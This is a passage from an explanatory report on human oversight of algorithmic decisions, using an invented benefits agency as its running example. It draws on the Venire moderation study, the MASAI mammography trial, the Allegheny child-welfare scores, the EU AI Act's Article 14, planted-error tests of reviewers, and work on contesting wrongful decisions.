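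That result depends on the inputs. If a wrongful refusal really costs more than about 2,200 units, or if the model overstates the probability of fraud by more than about six percentage points, reviewing every refusal is the better policy. After Michigan, both mistakes seem plausible. An agency unsure of its probabilities and costs should probably start by reviewing every refusal, and allow exceptions only where random checks have shown they are safe.

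#### Cases where reviewers would disagree

Another option is to look for cases on which reviewers would disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system built to do this for Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules. One moderator usually decides each case alone, but audits have found that moderators disagree on up to 23% of cases, so whether a post is removed can depend on which moderator reviews it.

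Venire's model predicts how each member of the team would vote on a post. It can learn this from ordinary moderation logs, which usually record one person's decision per post. When the model predicts a split vote, or predicts that most colleagues would disagree with the moderator who has just decided, the system recommends a panel, which settles the case by majority vote.

Koshy and colleagues simulated several ways of choosing cases for a panel, using 107,620 comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity. On the panel, a second person gave an opinion, and a third broke any tie. The best method picked cases where the first person's decision differed from the predicted majority decision. Sending just over 30% of cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them.

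Picking the cases with the most predicted disagreement for review barely improved consistency, because when a team is split almost evenly over a post, a second opinion is nearly as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. A panel helps more when the first moderator's view differs from that of most of the team.

The savings were smaller in a more realistic test. Koshy and colleagues hired crowd workers to apply a real rule against rudeness from r/ChangeMyView, a debating community. They trained the model on 3,280 comments with one label each. About 60% of cases had to go to a panel to get nearly the full benefit. The model was 62% accurate at predicting whether raters would largely agree, about as accurate as people were.

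Six moderators then tried Venire on real cases while thinking aloud. Five said they would consider a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own decision, and several said a matching prediction persuaded them not to start one. The sessions were short and used copied cases, so they are not evidence of whether a tired team would keep using panels. One moderator interviewed earlier warned that after a three-day delay, the post is gone and the answer hardly matters.

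Venire's measure of success is agreement with the majority, which suits a community's rule about rudeness but is less suited to fraud, because the majority can be wrong about whether fraud occurred. All of Michigan's investigators might have agreed that a claimant's averaged wages showed she had worked, and a search for disagreement would have missed her case. At a benefits agency, the method would be more useful for finding caseworkers who refuse claims their colleagues would pay.

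### A trial of routing in breast screening

The largest field test of routing cases by risk is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, although very few of the women screened have cancer and breast radiologists are scarce. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system that used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

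*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes using an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each examination. The AI scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, could also see marks on suspicious areas. They made every decision to recall a woman for more tests. If the AI failed to produce a score, the examination went to standard reading.

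*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on the cancers that screening missed.

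| | Routing with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The most important test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because a skipped reading might have missed something. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more of them. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target. Chance could easily explain the 12% difference, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced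 breast cancers* (2026) presents it as an established reduction.

It's unclear whether routing helped radiologists find the extra cancers, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images and the trial can't separate the two effects. Some of the extra cancers may also have been harmless. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group, and some cancers of this kind never cause trouble.

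MASAI sent the riskiest cases to two readers, while Chow's rule selects the most uncertain ones. In breast screening these are mostly the same cases. Even among examinations with a score of 10, only about one woman in 14 had a cancer that the radiologists found, so even a high score almost never meant that a woman clearly had cancer. But in the benefits agency, many high-scoring claims may be clearly fraudulent, in which case a second reader would be more useful on claims with middling scores.

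At least one radiologist looked at every woman's images in the trial, just as at least one moderator looks at every post in Venire. Neither study tested what happens when nobody looks, and Gommers, quoted by ecancer, said that the trial doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI. The interim figures do give a reason to consider leaving low-scoring images to AI alone. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and only six of the 244 cancers radiologists found were among these women. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of past scans, which estimated that similar triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. These are only estimates because nobody had acted on the AI's scores in that study.

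Many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Regions with less experienced radiologists may not match the results of the MASAI trial, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. The trial used a single AI system and one type of mammography machine. It collected no data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI's scores were less reliable for some groups of women.

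The researchers followed the women for two years, so they could count the cancers that both methods missed. To get comparable evidence, a benefits agency would have to reinvestigate a random sample of the claims its system had decided alone.

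## Making human review catch wrong decisions

When a caseworker reviews a claim before the agency refuses it, she protects the claimant only if she notices that the recommendation is wrong and changes it. Michigan's investigators often failed to do this, and the state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings they had taken part in. Staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania did better, although their tool was sometimes badly wrong.

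### Pretrial risk scores

Some early experiments were discouraging. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked crowd workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial, and showed some of them a score from a risk-assessment tool. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the tool alone. With the tool's help they were also more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants, according to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020). Dressel and Farid, who also compared crowd workers with an algorithm, found no effect of race on people's judgments.

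Judges deciding real cases can have a similar problem to crowd workers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a study of bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to see risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. Judges also overrode "low" and "moderate" ratings more often when the defendant was Black. Overrides can therefore add unfairness as well as remove it.

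### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Hotline workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to score most reports from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen marks the report as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

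After launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of real information, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. The error allowed a test that would have been unethical to run on families deliberately. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

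The workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When a report should have been marked mandatory, they were about as likely to investigate it regardless of what the screen showed, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

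The investigators' later findings suggest the workers had noticed real danger. Among investigated reports in the same 11-to-15 band, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The hotline workers avoided many errors of omission, but they still investigated most of the families whom the tool had marked by mistake. A wrong score here is one that differed from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child.

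### Racial gaps at the same hotline

A second team compared the hotline workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The team reran its analysis after the county supplied better data, and published the new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
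|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The staff kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap was nearly as large as before the county began using the tool. The middle row also assumes that the county would investigate every child the tool rated as high risk, 58% of the total. That is more than the staff investigated, so the two policies differ in the number of children investigated as well as in fairness. The ratios still show a smaller disparity when staff made the decisions. If the county had followed the tool alone, it would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times as often when staff used the tool.

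The comparison of accuracy is much less reliable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. Accuracy is also hard to define here because it depends on whether a child later entered foster care, which an investigation can lead to.

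### A randomised trial in child protection

The hotline studies examine past decisions, so other changes at the county could explain part of the results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in another US county. Teams of about five social workers could look up a risk score for a randomly chosen group of reported families. The score, from 1 to 20, rated the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams worked as usual on the other families. They did not have to consult or follow the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

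Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or simply picking the highest scores. Their notes suggest that with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could give more attention to what had changed since, such as who was now living in the home. The gains were largest on complicated reports.

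Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate is weaker evidence than the rest, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone. Differences in harm between groups of children roughly halved with the tool, but chance could explain that result, and only 4% of the children in the sample were Black.

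### More than a hundred experiments on people and AI

These child-protection results are better than average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

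The differences are expressed as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

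AI usually helped people, but people with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. One experiment used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

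A reviewer raises accuracy above the system's own only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. If the system is right with probability *m*, she corrects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and overturns a share *o* of its right ones, this means

(1 − *m*)*c* > *mo*

Suppose she corrects half of the mistakes. With a system that is right 73% of the time, she can overturn up to 18% of the correct recommendations before her review does more harm than good. With one that is right 90% of the time the limit is 5.6%, and at 99% it is 0.5%. A better system therefore leaves her much less room for error of her own. (This counts all mistakes as equal. If a wrongful refusal does more damage than a wrongful payment, a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may still be worth having.)

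The experiments vary widely, and they used models from before mid-2023. Most also used tests with a fixed answer, which favours the AI because real reviewers would have to consider things that such tests leave out.

### Why the results differ

Access to outside information is probably the main reason some reviewers caught wrong decisions and others didn't. Hotline workers had the phone call and the original records, including the correct entries that the tool had read as zeros. Green and Chen's crowd workers judged strangers from a short written profile and couldn't phone a relative or search records. A reviewer who has only the model's inputs can sometimes spot an odd conclusion, but she can't tell that a payslip belongs to somebody else. Michigan's investigators had this problem because they worked with the same averaged wages as the program.

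Showing reviewers more about the model is a poor substitute. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The Allegheny tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

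Outside information is useless to a reviewer who has no time to read it. The social workers in the randomised trial had only minutes for each family, but they worked in a team, with one person looking up records while another took notes. A caseworker handling 30 files a day alone has to do both jobs. An agency should compare the time its staff have with the time needed to read the documents that could prove a recommendation wrong.

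A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes for people to miss, but as the calculation above shows, each unnecessary override does more harm. People who rarely see mistakes may also stop looking for them.

Freedom to disagree helped in child protection. Allegheny's workers could turn down a mandatory investigation with a supervisor's approval, and the teams in the trial could ignore the score entirely. But more freedom isn't always better, as the Kentucky judges show. It is useful to a reviewer who has information the tool lacks and a reason to use it well.

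### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other information shows it to be wrong. Even diligent people can develop it. When a system has been right for months, it is reasonable to turn your attention to other work, and if nothing bad happens you will probably do it more. Parasuraman and Manzey called the result "learned carelessness". De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure make people rely too much on such systems.

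The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a tool after they have seen it make mistakes. The clinical officers in Kenya who fully followed only a fifth of their red alerts may have been somewhat averse to the tool, or may just have been busy. An agency that trains caseworkers only to distrust the system could replace overreliance with aversion.

A reviewer who sees a high risk score before examining the case can anchor on it, noticing the facts that fit the score and passing over those that don't. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests having reviewers judge the case before they see the system's output. People tend to like systems that work this way less, but making them think first seems to reduce anchoring.

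Accountability is harder to get right. People who expect to explain their decisions may check more carefully. But if a caseworker has to write a report only when she overrides the system, agreeing with it takes less work. Asking for a one-line reason whether she agrees or overrides would remove that difference.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. They also expect her to take over when something goes wrong, although the automation has removed the routine work that kept her in practice.

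Suppose a caseworker handles equal numbers of easy and hard claims, and gets 5% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones wrong. Her overall error rate is 15%. If the agency automates the easy claims, her error rate immediately rises to 25%, though her ability hasn't changed. A year later it may be even higher, because she no longer sees the ordinary files from which she learned to recognize unusual ones.

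Research on colonoscopy, cited in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), raised the concern that doctors who had worked with AI were losing skill. In Allegheny, the workers who spotted the bad scores had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A sensible precaution is to have every caseworker decide some ordinary claims each month without any recommendation, and to train new staff that way first.

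### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. They see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and each condition addresses something that could stop her from reducing it.

- **Understanding** (they call it epistemic access) means that she knows enough about the case, the system and her options to see that something is wrong and what would help.
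- **Self-control** means that she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or hours of dull monitoring can take this away.
- **Power to intervene** means that her action really changes the result. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- **Fitting intentions** means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the other three and use them to do harm.

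Reviewers can have the wrong intentions without malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must also watch for unfairness in the software that ranks candidates. If correcting the unfairness means interviewing people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. A caseworker with a target for money saved faces a similar conflict when she reviews a claim marked as fraud.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much is enough. The conditions are therefore useful for finding out why a review process fails, but not for showing that one works. A caseworker could seem to meet all four and still miss half of the wrong refusals.

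Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human review into five groups, drawing on earlier research and on ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022. The examples here come from the invented benefits agency.

| Where the failure lies | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| The machine | A data feed attaches one claimant's wages to another's file |
| The process and workflow | Staff get four minutes for a file that takes fifteen |
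| The interface between person and machine | The summary leaves out the claimant's letter |
| The person | A caseworker stops opening files after a month of good recommendations |
| Outside circumstances | A minister demands more refusals |

The 2018 Uber crash involved all five. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian for about four seconds because its programmers hadn't provided for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The company expected the operator to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. She had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was allegedly watching her phone. The company's safety culture was poor, yet she was later held legally responsible and the company was not. Telling operators to pay attention would have dealt with only one of these failures.

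The likely failures also depend on the reviewer's role. Chiodo and colleagues expect reviewers who can only stop a system to suffer most from boredom and automation bias. They expect reviewers who make one choice at the end to depend heavily on what the screen shows, and note that a long exchange with the system can tire a reviewer. These expectations are based on reasoning rather than measured failure rates.

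### Organising the work

A reviewer who keeps finding the same error needs someone who can fix its cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, proposes at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a caseworker corrects individual recommendations. In the systemic layer, developers look at patterns and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. People in every layer monitor the system, assess the risk, make decisions, intervene, and pass on problems they can't solve.

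Gaube and colleagues turn this into a template with questions about who does each job, what information they receive, and what they have the authority to do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. The trials show that the template helps people find gaps in oversight on paper, but they didn't measure whether reviewers then caught more errors.

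The work also has to be bearable for months. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that people are more likely to want to do oversight well if the job is satisfying and they can see that their contribution matters. Faas and colleagues applied such ideas with the eight tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI assistant and statistics students. After two months, at the same time as the assistant's only update, the team changed the review screen so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, message students directly and receive comments on their own feedback.

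Tutors liked choosing which conversations to read, and sharing them gave the group a sense of community. All but one rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, but they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it changed anything. One tutor realised they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another, because nobody had settled what the assistant was supposed to do. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't make up for the lack of a connection between a reviewer's corrections and what happens next. The study had eight tutors and didn't count the errors they caught, so it is evidence about the experience of reviewing more than about its accuracy.

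Even people who know a technology well take shortcuts when supervising it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 about supervising AI agents that write software. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks.

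The code was often too long to read closely, and developers had to review it again after every correction. So some checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others accepted code that passed its tests, or skimmed it for anything odd. Developers tended to trust the agent when the subject was new to them, even though that was when they were least able to spot a mistake. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

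Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. Good tests may well catch more errors than a tired person reading code. But a caseworker who reads the AI's summary instead of the file takes a similar shortcut and has no test to catch a letter the summary left out. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the interviewers, so other workplaces may have different habits.

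### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes some of this law for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system.

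The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign human review to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

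The start date for these duties depends on whether a proposed delay has become law. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses, including benefits, and a year later to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. For an agency in December 2026, Article 14 therefore either already applies or is still a year away. The Act's current consolidated text shows which dates are in force.

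Article 14 matches Sterz and colleagues' conditions on understanding and the power to intervene fairly well, but it is weaker on the other two. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still defer to the system, and a caseworker who understands the system perfectly may still miss errors with only four minutes for each file. Chiodo and colleagues argue that having a person who can only stop the system shouldn't count as effective oversight, and they want the law to specify which kinds of involvement are enough. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Gaube and colleagues note that testing whether oversight meets the legal requirements is difficult.

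### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents for his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, and argued that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may then make things worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

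Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but reply that people sometimes catch automated errors and that researchers are learning what helps them. In one example they give, software produces a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, restricting people's choice like this made the final decisions more accurate. The Allegheny workers corrected bad scores in real cases, which is another reply to Green.

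These replies show that oversight can work, which Green's proposal doesn't rule out. His objection is still strong against rules that an agency can satisfy just by adding a human reviewer, but much weaker against rules that require the agency to measure how well the reviewer catches wrong decisions. Review also can't make an unlawful rule lawful, as Robodebt showed.

### A test with planted errors

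The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant recommendations that are known to be wrong and count how many they correct. For example, an agency could take 200 closed claims that specialists have decided a second time, disguise the names and dates, and attach a wrong recommendation to each. It would mix these claims into caseworkers' ordinary queues over a few months and set the software to block any letters or payments for them. Staff should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are in them.

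Suppose the caseworkers correct 120 of the 200. The catch rate is 60%, and the 95% interval is roughly

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200)

or about 53% to 67%. If the planted files resemble the real mistakes, the agency can work out what this means for claimants. Of the 2,850 honest people its model flags each year, caseworkers would clear about 1,710 and refuse about 1,140. Allowing for the interval, the number refused could be anywhere from about 940 to 1,340.

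The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent. If ten caseworkers review 20 planted files each and some are clearly better than others, the real interval is wider. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, it would run from about 48% to 72%. Spreading the same files over more people narrows the interval.

The agency must also measure how often caseworkers overturn correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. Suppose it also plants 200 correct recommendations to refuse fraudulent claims, and caseworkers overturn 20 of them, or 10% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 14%). At that rate, the agency would pay 400 of the 4,000 fraudulent claims that the model flags each year.

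Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. A standard measure of the first is

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(rate of overturning correct recommendations)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. For 60% and 10%, *d*′ is about 1.5. A second team that corrected 80% of the wrong recommendations but overturned 24% of the correct ones would also have a *d*′ of about 1.5. It is no better at telling honest claims from fraudulent ones, only readier to disagree with the model.

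The team that is readier to pay could still be the better choice. It would refuse 570 honest people instead of 1,140, but pay 960 fraudulent claims instead of 400. At the agency's earlier costs of 1,000 units for a wrongful refusal and 400 for a wrongful payment, its mistakes would total 954,000 units a year, compared with 1,300,000 for the first team. An agency might therefore get a quick improvement by telling staff to pay when in doubt, whereas raising *d*′ takes better information, more time or more skill.

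The average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 100 of the planted errors were visible in the file, such as a sum that doesn't add up, and caseworkers corrected 80 of them. Finding the other 100 required a phone call or a document from outside the file, and caseworkers corrected 40. The overall rate is still 60%, but the agency now knows that its staff need the time and authority to make phone calls. It should also plant some wrong recommendations to pay, since people may miss different things when the system flags no problem.

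Planting 200 errors hardly changes the work at this agency, where two in five flags are already wrong. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the planted files could make mistakes several times as common, which might make staff more alert than usual. An agency with such a system should spread the files over a longer period. In either case, the test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant, so specialists still need to recheck a random sample of real decisions.

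Caseworkers tested with planted errors should see their results soon afterwards, along with the document that would have revealed each error. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a system's errors in training get better at spotting them later. If managers use the results to punish caseworkers, the caseworkers will probably learn to override any decision that looks planted.

The agency can also use the test to find out what would improve review. It could randomly give half of its caseworkers twice as long for each file, or have them record their own decision before they see the recommendation, and compare both error rates between the two groups. With 100 planted errors in each group, it could reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, but it would need several times as many to detect a rise to 70%.

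## Correcting harmful decisions

Even if caseworkers catch 60% of wrong recommendations, the benefits agency still stops the payments of 1,140 honest people a year. One of them might be the claimant whose bank account holds her mother's savings. She explained this in a letter, but the AI's summary left it out and the caseworker never opened the full file. Someone has to reverse the decision to stop her payments and repair the damage it has done. The agency also needs to find the other people it has wronged in the same way, most of whom will probably never complain.

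### Contestation and recourse

A claimant who contests a decision argues that it was wrong, while one who seeks recourse accepts that it followed the rules and asks what she could change to get a different one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define the two by what the claimant believes. A rejected borrower who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid the loan, whereas one who seeks recourse agrees that she probably would not have and looks for a way to become someone who would. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that contestation aims to change a past decision and recourse a future one.

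Recourse and contesting a decision require different information. Many systems explain a decision with a counterfactual, a small change in the person's data that would have changed the result. The agency might tell the claimant that it would have paid her if she had £4,000 less in savings. This helps her with recourse, since she could move her mother's money to another account and perhaps get paid next time. But the agency would still owe her the missed payments, and it would go on counting money that other claimants hold for their parents. To contest the decision, she needs to know that the agency treated the whole balance as hers.

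One explanation will rarely help a person both seek recourse and contest a decision. An explanation for recourse has to concern something she can change, such as her work experience, but Huang and Grote point out that the strongest grounds for contesting a decision are often things she can't change, such as her race or age.

### What has to happen after a wrong decision

A claimant has to learn about a decision before she can challenge it. Some people in Michigan never did, because the MiDAS system sent fraud questionnaires to old addresses. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail, and the first is that the person doesn't know why the decision went against her.

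A person contesting a decision needs evidence as well as an explanation. If an agency's letter gives "undeclared savings" as the reason, she can't check it without knowing which account the agency looked at and what balance it recorded. Stewart thinks researchers and regulators have concentrated on explanations and neglected the evidence people need to check them.

Next, the claimant has to reach someone with the authority to correct the decision. The person who answers the agency's phone may see the mistake on the screen but have no permission to fix it. If there is an appeal officer, that officer needs a clear standard for judging evidence. Otherwise, one officer will accept a note from the claimant's mother while another demands five years of bank statements. Stewart's third and fourth failures are having nowhere to take the evidence and no clear standard for judging it.

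His fifth is a successful challenge that changes nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but does not correct the record. Even a prompt reversal may not be enough, because the claimant may have paid bank charges when her rent payment bounced, and another department may have copied the fraud marker from her file. The agency also has to cover the charges and correct every copy of the record.

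The agency can prevent much of this damage by continuing to pay claimants until it has decided their appeals. Suppose it pays £400 a month, appeals take two months, and 570 honest and 400 fraudulent claimants appeal. Paying all of them costs £776,000, of which £320,000 goes to fraudsters. The agency may later recover some of the money paid to fraudsters, but it can't undo an eviction that happens because it stopped paying an honest claimant.

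What the people in the system can do for the claimant depends on their role.

| Role | For this claimant | For other people |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Nothing, unless she can pass the file to someone with authority | Gives the next model a better example |
| Expert evaluator | The same | Can get the model corrected or withdrawn |
| Reviewer | Can prevent the stop, but usually can't reopen it later | Can report a fault that keeps recurring |
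| Supervisor | Can order staff to reopen her case, if the rules allow | Can change the threshold or switch the system off |
| Appeal officer | Can reverse the stop | Can report the cause, but someone else must find the other cases |
| Court | Can order the agency to act | Can forbid the use of an unlawful rule |

Under full automation, the claimant depends entirely on how errors are corrected after her payments stop. Even with a reviewer, she may have no remedy if the reviewer misses the letter and there is no appeal.

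### How much evidence is enough

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. To trigger a review, a claimant only has to show a serious possibility of error. For example, a woman whose payments were stopped over money in her account might do this with a bank statement showing her mother's pension arriving each month. To overturn the decision, she might also need proof that the older money in the account was her mother's. An agency that demands this proof before opening a review will turn away people who are right, because the document they need may be in the agency's own file.

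Freiesleben and colleagues set out more formally what a person might have to prove. Let *y* be 1 if a claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. Let *x* be the true facts about the claimant, *p*(*x*) the true probability of fraud given those facts, and *τ* the threshold above which the agency stops a payment. The agency doesn't know any of these except *τ*. It has the facts on file, *x̃*, and a model's estimate, *p̂*, and it stops the payment if

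*p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*

A stop is "epistemically contestable" if the true facts do not support it, meaning that the true probability of fraud, *p*(*x*), is at or below the threshold *τ*. It is "normatively contestable" if the claimant is honest, whatever the probability. An honest woman can therefore have good grounds to contest a stop even if 90% of claimants in her circumstances commit fraud and the model worked perfectly.

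Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is evidence that the decision relied on a wrong fact, such as a bank balance belonging to someone else with the same name. The claimant has to show the correct figure and that the model would have given a different answer with it. To do this, she needs to see her data and query the model.

A decision may also need correcting because the model never considered some evidence, such as a claimant's letter. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more facts into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker uses the best possible model both with and without them. Agencies don't have such a model for every document someone might send. The claimant therefore has to persuade a person that her letter matters, and an articulate claimant may do this better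 than an equally honest one who struggles with forms.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. An engineer who trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the agency trains 100 models that are all equally defensible, and 65 of them would stop the woman's payment while 35 would not. If stopping is what the facts support, 35 of the models are wrong about her, and if paying is, 65 are. At least 35% are wrong either way. In general, the chance that a model chosen at random from such a set gets her case wrong is at least

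min(share that stop, share that pay)

This is a good reason to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues think it can also justify a reversal, which is harder to accept when most of the models agree with the agency. The measure can also be falsely reassuring. If all 100 models learned from the same prejudiced labels, they might all make the same wrong decision, and the formula would then give a minimum of zero.

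#### What explanations can't prove

Explanations of the model's behaviour are weaker evidence than any of these. Suppose an explanation suggests that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which seems absurd to her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even if her intuition is right, the conflict proves only that the model is inaccurate somewhere among cases similar to hers, so the decision about her may still be correct.

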